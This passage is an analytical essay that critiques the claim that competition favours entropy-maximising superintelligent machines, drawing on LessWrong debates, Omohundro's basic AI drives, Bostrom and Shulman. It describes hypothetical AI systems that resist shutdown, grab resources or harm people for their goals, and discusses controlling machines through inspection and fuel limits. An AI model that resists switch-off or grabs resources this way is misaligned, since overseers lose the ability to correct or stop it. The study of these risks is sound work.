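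He also rejected the idea that civilisation is a collection of brains. Brains are only about 2% of human body mass, he wrote, and companies, stock markets and machines maximise things as well. Mass is a strange measure of influence, and another commenter noted that brains use closer to 20% of the body's energy. Although a market can move in a direction that no trader intended, traders and companies respond to prices and profits, and a company that found a way to halve its fuel bill would use it.

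These replies rest on Tyler's claims that people seek pleasure because it helps them to reproduce, and that organisms reproduce, ultimately, because that is the best way to maximise entropy. The first claim is ordinary evolutionary biology, but it doesn't mean that reproduction is what people want. The LessWrong essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a hypothetical organism whose only goal is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes. It would eat because it knew that starving organisms leave no offspring. It would give up fatty foods on learning that they no longer helped it pass on its genes, and it would never invent condoms. Humans instead have separate appetites that evolved because they aided reproduction, and these appetites persist even when they no longer do so.

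When Ghatanathoah brought up condoms, Tyler replied that many humans fail to maximise their fitness largely because they are "malfunctioning", most often because ideas have hijacked them like parasites. But a couple who want two children and have two are malfunctioning only by the standard of maximum fitness, which they never adopted. Treating ideas as parasites may still be a useful way to study how they spread.

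The second link also has a problem with the direction of causation. Even if reproducing populations produce the most entropy, as this section has granted Tyler, they may produce it because they reproduce, rather than reproduce in order to produce it. Selection for reproduction already explains why organisms breed.

The objection is to calling the maximum a goal. The descriptive claim could still be true, because a by-product can reach a maximum, and a physicist could in principle measure it without deciding what anything is for.

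### What the physics implies about values

The word "purpose" makes it easy to confuse the two claims. Tyler recommended *The Purpose of Life* (2011), a book by Eric Schneider and Dorion Sagan, and a commenter, apparently Ghatanathoah again, harshly criticized its title. The commenter argued that people looking for life's purpose want values and ideals to live by, but Schneider and Sagan had treated the laws of physics as a person and worked out what that person seemed to want. In the commenter's view, this may be a memorable way to describe nature, but it offers no ideals.

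Tyler would need another premise to derive advice from the physics, such as that people ought to promote whatever nature maximises, and he never defends one. Ghatanathoah left open whether ethical statements might reduce to statements about nature, and insisted only that what is common in nature isn't necessarily good. This seems clearly right, since parasites are very common. A law that no one can break also can't guide anyone. Another commenter made this point by proposing a religion whose commandments would include being made of matter and increasing entropy.

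Ghatanathoah tried to settle the matter with the dilemma about torturing fifty children in return for an exploding star, adding that the police and Tyler's friends would never find out. Ghatanathoah was sure Tyler would refuse, and took this to show that Tyler cared more about doing right than about entropy.

Unless life spreads to other stars, Tyler is wrong to reply that the living systems destroyed by an explosion could have produced more entropy than the explosion itself. If the star exploded as a supernova, it would release about 10⁴⁴ joules as light and fast-moving gas. The Earth absorbs sunlight at about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, so it would take about 26 billion billion years to absorb that much energy. Fifty people living for 80 years on 100 watts of food each would use only about 10¹³ joules.

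The reply missed the point. The commenter asparisi asked whether Tyler would happily make the trade if the explosion destroyed no living systems. Ghatanathoah explained that the star was far away for that reason, and said to assume that the explosion would create more entropy than the children ever could. Tyler still didn't say what he would do. Ghatanathoah complained that a denial would have taken ten seconds, and another commenter advised Tyler to give one.

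The complaint that Tyler dodged the question is fair, although even Ghatanathoah didn't believe that Tyler would hurt anyone, and called entropy his "Fake Utility Function", meaning a principle he professed but didn't act on. Tyler eventually replied that he had only been describing, and that the "horrifying moral position" was his critic's misunderstanding. This defence is plausible for the remark about entropy and paperclips, but it doesn't cover his warning about a "screwed-up" civilisation, which needs a separate justification.

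The dilemma is a very strong objection to the rule that people ought to maximise entropy, because almost everyone would refuse the aliens' offer and think it right to refuse. But it doesn't count against the claim that human populations tend to maximise entropy. Tyler could have said that people willing to torture children make dangerous neighbours, that selection has therefore left most people with a horror of it, and that groups with this horror cooperate better and end up using more energy. That explanation may well be wrong, but it predicts that people would refuse to torture the children.

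## Whether machines with other goals would lose out

Tyler's warning about machines could be sound even if entropy is only a by-product of life, because it requires only that machines with goals other than entropy production tend to lose to rivals. He argues for this in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, in a few steps that need to be checked separately.

### From any goal to a handicap

Tyler's first premise in *Stopping Superintelligence* is that engineers can give a machine practically any goal. He treats this as an assumption, since some designs might not allow full control. His example is a machine built to mine gold, which might reduce the whole planet to rubble in search of gold atoms. It would resist attempts to switch it off, because that would slow production.

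Tyler then argues that such a goal could last. Competition normally weeds out goals that put an agent at a disadvantage, but a single agent in charge of everything could decide which of its successors flourished, replacing natural selection with its own rules. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls a world with one highest decision-making power a "singleton". That power could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could permanently protect activities that people value but that don't help anyone compete, because a smaller power that subsidised them would lose ground to its neighbours. Tyler worries about what happens when a singleton meets something from outside.

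Several writers had proposed building superintelligent machines to obey humans, and Tyler thinks this dependency would eventually become a handicap. Humans travel badly in space, so a machine that kept them around would tend to stay on its home planet, exposed to large meteorites. He also illustrates the handicap with a scene from *Superman II*, in which the villain Zod notices that Superman cares about humans and exploits this to attack him. Tyler cites Hollerith in support, who calls departures from the most fundamental goal "moral contaminants".

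The last step of Tyler's argument concerns competition with another civilisation. He concedes that a meeting is unlikely any time soon, but thinks one may well happen eventually. If the two sides had incompatible goals, one would probably drive the other out.

The meteorites are a weak example, because a machine that cares about humans doesn't have to stay on Earth with them. It could leave a guardian behind and send out probes with no people aboard. Obedience is a bigger problem, because a probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer to a question it sent to Earth.

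Zod's trick of threatening what an opponent values can be used against any agent that wants something, not only a kind one. A rival could threaten to scatter the gold-mining machine's gold, or to put a star's worth of fuel where an entropy maximiser could never burn it.

The prediction that one side would drive out the other resembles the ecological rule that when two species live on the same resource in the same way, the less efficient one usually dies out. Bostrom doubts that this applies to advanced agents, because they can form alliances and might be able to prove, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, that they will never defect. Some of the less efficient agents could then survive by joining the winning side early.

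### Means that suit almost any end

If almost any departure from God's utility function is a weakness, it matters what that function contains. In 2008 Tyler suggested that three other people had reached the same idea but used different names for it.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced machines of almost any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". A chess-playing robot, for example, might rob people at cash machines to buy chess books and extra computing power.

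Roko wanted machines to pursue what he called universal instrumental values for their own sake, and these aims are of the same kind. Hollerith's goal system zero aims to make the "goal-implementing process", roughly the machine and whatever carries on its work, more secure and robust, and to improve the model of reality available to that process, mainly through physics and cosmology. Hollerith expected the first aim to involve sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light.

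These are not quite Tyler's idea, because resources and security are means, whereas entropy production is an end for an entropy maximiser and a by-product for every other agent. A gold-miner, a machine running goal system zero and an entropy maximiser might behave almost identically for billions of years, but they would differ once each controlled only one last star. The gold-miner would use its star's energy to get gold. Goal system zero would keep as much fuel as it could in reserve, because burned fuel is no use in an emergency. The entropy maximiser would burn all of it.

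Yudkowsky replied to Roko that a means loses its point when someone pursues it for its own sake. Driving is useful for getting chocolate and attending dinner parties, and almost every intelligent agent finds travel useful. By Roko's rule, people should drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had missed such cases because he had considered only means that people already find attractive, such as creativity.

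A commenter suggested a nastier example, destroying every agent with different aims. Another, apparently Tyler, replied that this looks useful only to someone who ignores the resources it would take. This is sensible, but it fits badly with his prediction that one of two superintelligent agents would eventually exclude the other.

Roko had also thought his values were more objective than ordinary human ones. Yudkowsky agreed that "How many agents do this?" has a single correct answer once someone has fixed a way of counting possible agents. But he argued that the amount of health in a region also has a single correct answer if "health" is defined precisely enough, and that neither answer would persuade a paperclip maximiser to change its goal. Roko later accepted that the criticism was largely correct, and said he opposed writing brand new philosophical ideas into the goals of a first self-improving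 AI.

Shulman had raised a different objection to Roko's claim. An agent that wants to maximize suffering and one that wants to maximize pleasure will both seek power, but each would prefer the other to have less of it. Roko replied that he had meant only that each agent, considered alone, would find the same things useful.

Yudkowsky's objection mostly doesn't apply to Tyler, who had rejected the inference from means to ends. But the shared list of means creates another difficulty for him. If resources and security serve almost every goal, a gold-miner has as much reason to gather them as an entropy maximiser has. Any handicap must come from the resources the gold-miner uses on its goal, and when it uses them.

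### The cost of diverting 1%

Suppose two agents use captured energy to build more energy collectors, and each grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. One diverts 1% of its energy income to human welfare and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 9.9%. After t years, its size relative to its rival is

e^(0.099t) / e^(0.1t) = e^(−0.001t)

That is 90% after a century and e^(−1), or about 37%, after 1,000 years. After 10,000 years it is less than 0.005%. Tyler's argument is most persuasive here, because a small, steady disadvantage becomes decisive if growth continues long enough.

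But growth at that rate can't continue for long. An agent that started with the 20 trillion watts humanity now uses would need the Sun's entire output after about 306 years. The agent that diverted 1% would reach the same level three years later. If each had its own star, they would then be equal. If they had to share the Sun, the slower one would end up with about 43% of it. Both could then grow only by reaching other stars, and Bostrom notes that expansion even at the speed of light is far slower than exponential growth.

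The slower agent can also eliminate the gap by reinvesting everything now and using energy for human welfare later. A rival that uses 1% of its energy only to produce entropy falls behind at the same rate as the agent that uses 1% to help people, so it has the same reason to wait.

Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, applied this idea to interstellar colonisation. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that send out self-replicating probes. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Any probe needs an enormous store of software and data, and an instruction to create happy lives at the end might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Other equipment would probably make up most of the probe's mass, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow the probe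 by only a trillionth.

By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. They would cover that distance in about four days at close to the speed of light, so a rival that set off a week earlier would gain more from its head start than the Locusts gain from their goals.

If there were no limit to the distance, even a trillionth would matter, because after a trillion trillion light years the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, and Shulman argues that probes can reach only those within a few billion light years. As the last of these fill up, extra speed gains less and less, and the Eudaimonians can switch to producing welfare.

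A commenter called Tim, who is probably Tyler, disagreed. He warned that too much "happiness juice" now could leave people fat and slow, and then "eaten by fitter aliens", and he called conquering the universe "the first step". This is a reason to postpone happiness, which Shulman had already recommended. Tim also thought it bizarre to dictate a change of values to entities living billions of years from now, who would know better what they wanted. That objection is fairer, but it applies equally to telling them to maximise entropy.

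In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, a commenter, apparently Tyler, claimed that entropy maximisers have another advantage. The commenter argued that a machine that maximises carbon atoms tries to leave carbon behind, while an entropy maximiser would use it as fuel and so win, other things being equal. But a patient carbon maximiser would also burn carbon, as long as this brought it more carbon later. It would need to preserve only its final stock, which would put it at a disadvantage only if a rival still existed.

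The same commenter thought that an entropy maximiser could be a useful tool. If people could constrain the machine and had entropy to offer, they could reward it for doing what they wanted. Another participant called this "buck-passing" and asked why people shouldn't maximise what they wanted directly. The first commenter answered that other agents can often use a maximiser for their own ends, through trade or slavery, almost whatever it maximises. The scheme assumes that people can constrain the machine, which is the hardest part. A machine that can burn things can make its own entropy without waiting for a reward, so people would have to control its fuel. Keeping it short of fuel would give it just the kind of handicap Tyler warns about.

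### When the spending can't wait

Postponement fails if humans need protection throughout, since an agent can't neglect them for a billion years and then make it up to them. How much this matters depends on whether the cost grows with the agent. In the earlier example, suppose protection costs a fixed amount, equal to 1% of the agent's initial income. The agent's size after t years, as a multiple of its starting size, is then

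0.99 × e^(0.1t) + 0.01

Even after 1,000 years, the machine with other goals is still only about 1% smaller than its rival, or five weeks behind. An agent that had enclosed the Sun could leave humanity all the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs by giving up about one three-billionth of its supply.

Protecting humans holds a machine back much more at the start, when it shares a planet with them. A machine that has to keep the air breathable and the farmland intact can't build factories as freely as one that doesn't. A five-week delay might also matter more in a race between machines on Earth than in one between civilisations.

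Tyler mentions an even earlier race, between the builders. He expects that giving a machine human values would be a challenging engineering project and that less choosy builders would probably finish first. This is a more pressing concern than aliens, but it has little to do with entropy. The careful builders would take longer because their goal is hard to specify, even if their finished machine ran as efficiently as its rivals.

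Tyler also recommends that people regularly switch off powerful machines and inspect them, although he expects a strong temptation to leave such useful machines running. Switching a machine off for one day in every hundred would cut its growth from 10% to 9.9%, the same reduction as diverting 1% of its income. Postponing the inspections until the machine had finished growing would make little sense. Tyler's advice therefore handicaps the machine by his own standard, but it is still good advice because a badly chosen goal is a much more immediate danger than an alien fleet.

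An agent with a persistent enemy could need more resources for protection as it grows. One reader of Shulman's post argued that defending captured stars might take every resource, so the time for happiness would never come. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are large, and that a civilisation under threat could at least use its resources quickly. It might have to give up very slow projects, such as spreading its computing over trillions of years to exploit lower temperatures.

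Waiting also works only if the agent still has the same goal at the end. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep much of what they reached, but said this required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Computers can also compare redundant copies of their instructions, which makes damaging mutations far rarer than in animals.

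Bostrom agrees about copying errors, but thinks learning, growth and new combinations of mental parts could still change agents' values in ways nobody predicted. He also doubts that people who want there to be happy lives in the distant future would contribute enough to secure them, since each might leave it to others.

These are serious problems for the Eudaimonians, but an entropy maximiser that saves fuel to burn later also has to keep its values stable. If values drift and competition never ends, the likely survivors are Locusts, which burn energy only where it helps them spread.

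### Later arguments from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, makes a similar argument without relying on entropy. It disputes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that building a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal poses no special difficulty. The essay argues that, among agents that improve themselves and compete, there is a "systematic Darwinian advantage" for goals that lead an agent to become more intelligent, keep its options open and understand more of the world.

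Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds can be built, so facts about which minds win can't refute it. They seem to be right, but their reply doesn't count against Tyler's view. He accepts that machines could have practically any goal and predicts only which goals will last.

Another objection does bear on Tyler's argument. A commenter suggested that one power might take control without much difficulty and then face no competition. Tyler answered that even Rome and the British Empire, which dominated smaller worlds, did not escape selection. A power that stopped becoming more intelligent would eventually decay, and selection would resume among its parts. But those empires consisted of people with their own purposes, many of whom wanted to be rid of the empire. A machine that can check every copy of itself against the original is better protected, although Bostrom's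 point about learning suggests the protection wouldn't be perfect.

The author expects the pursuit of intelligence to win in the end, if anything does. Someone else in the discussion thought the most natural winners might be locusts that "just spread fast and eat negentropy". They and Tyler predict three different winners from much the same premise about competition, so the premise does not single out entropy production.

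The commenter who raised the locusts also mentioned effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress. According to the commenter, some of its early supporters held that producing entropy is good and that anyone could join the winning side by siding with the second law of thermodynamics. These views resemble Tyler's, but that does not show that the supporters had read him, since similar ideas go back to Lotka.
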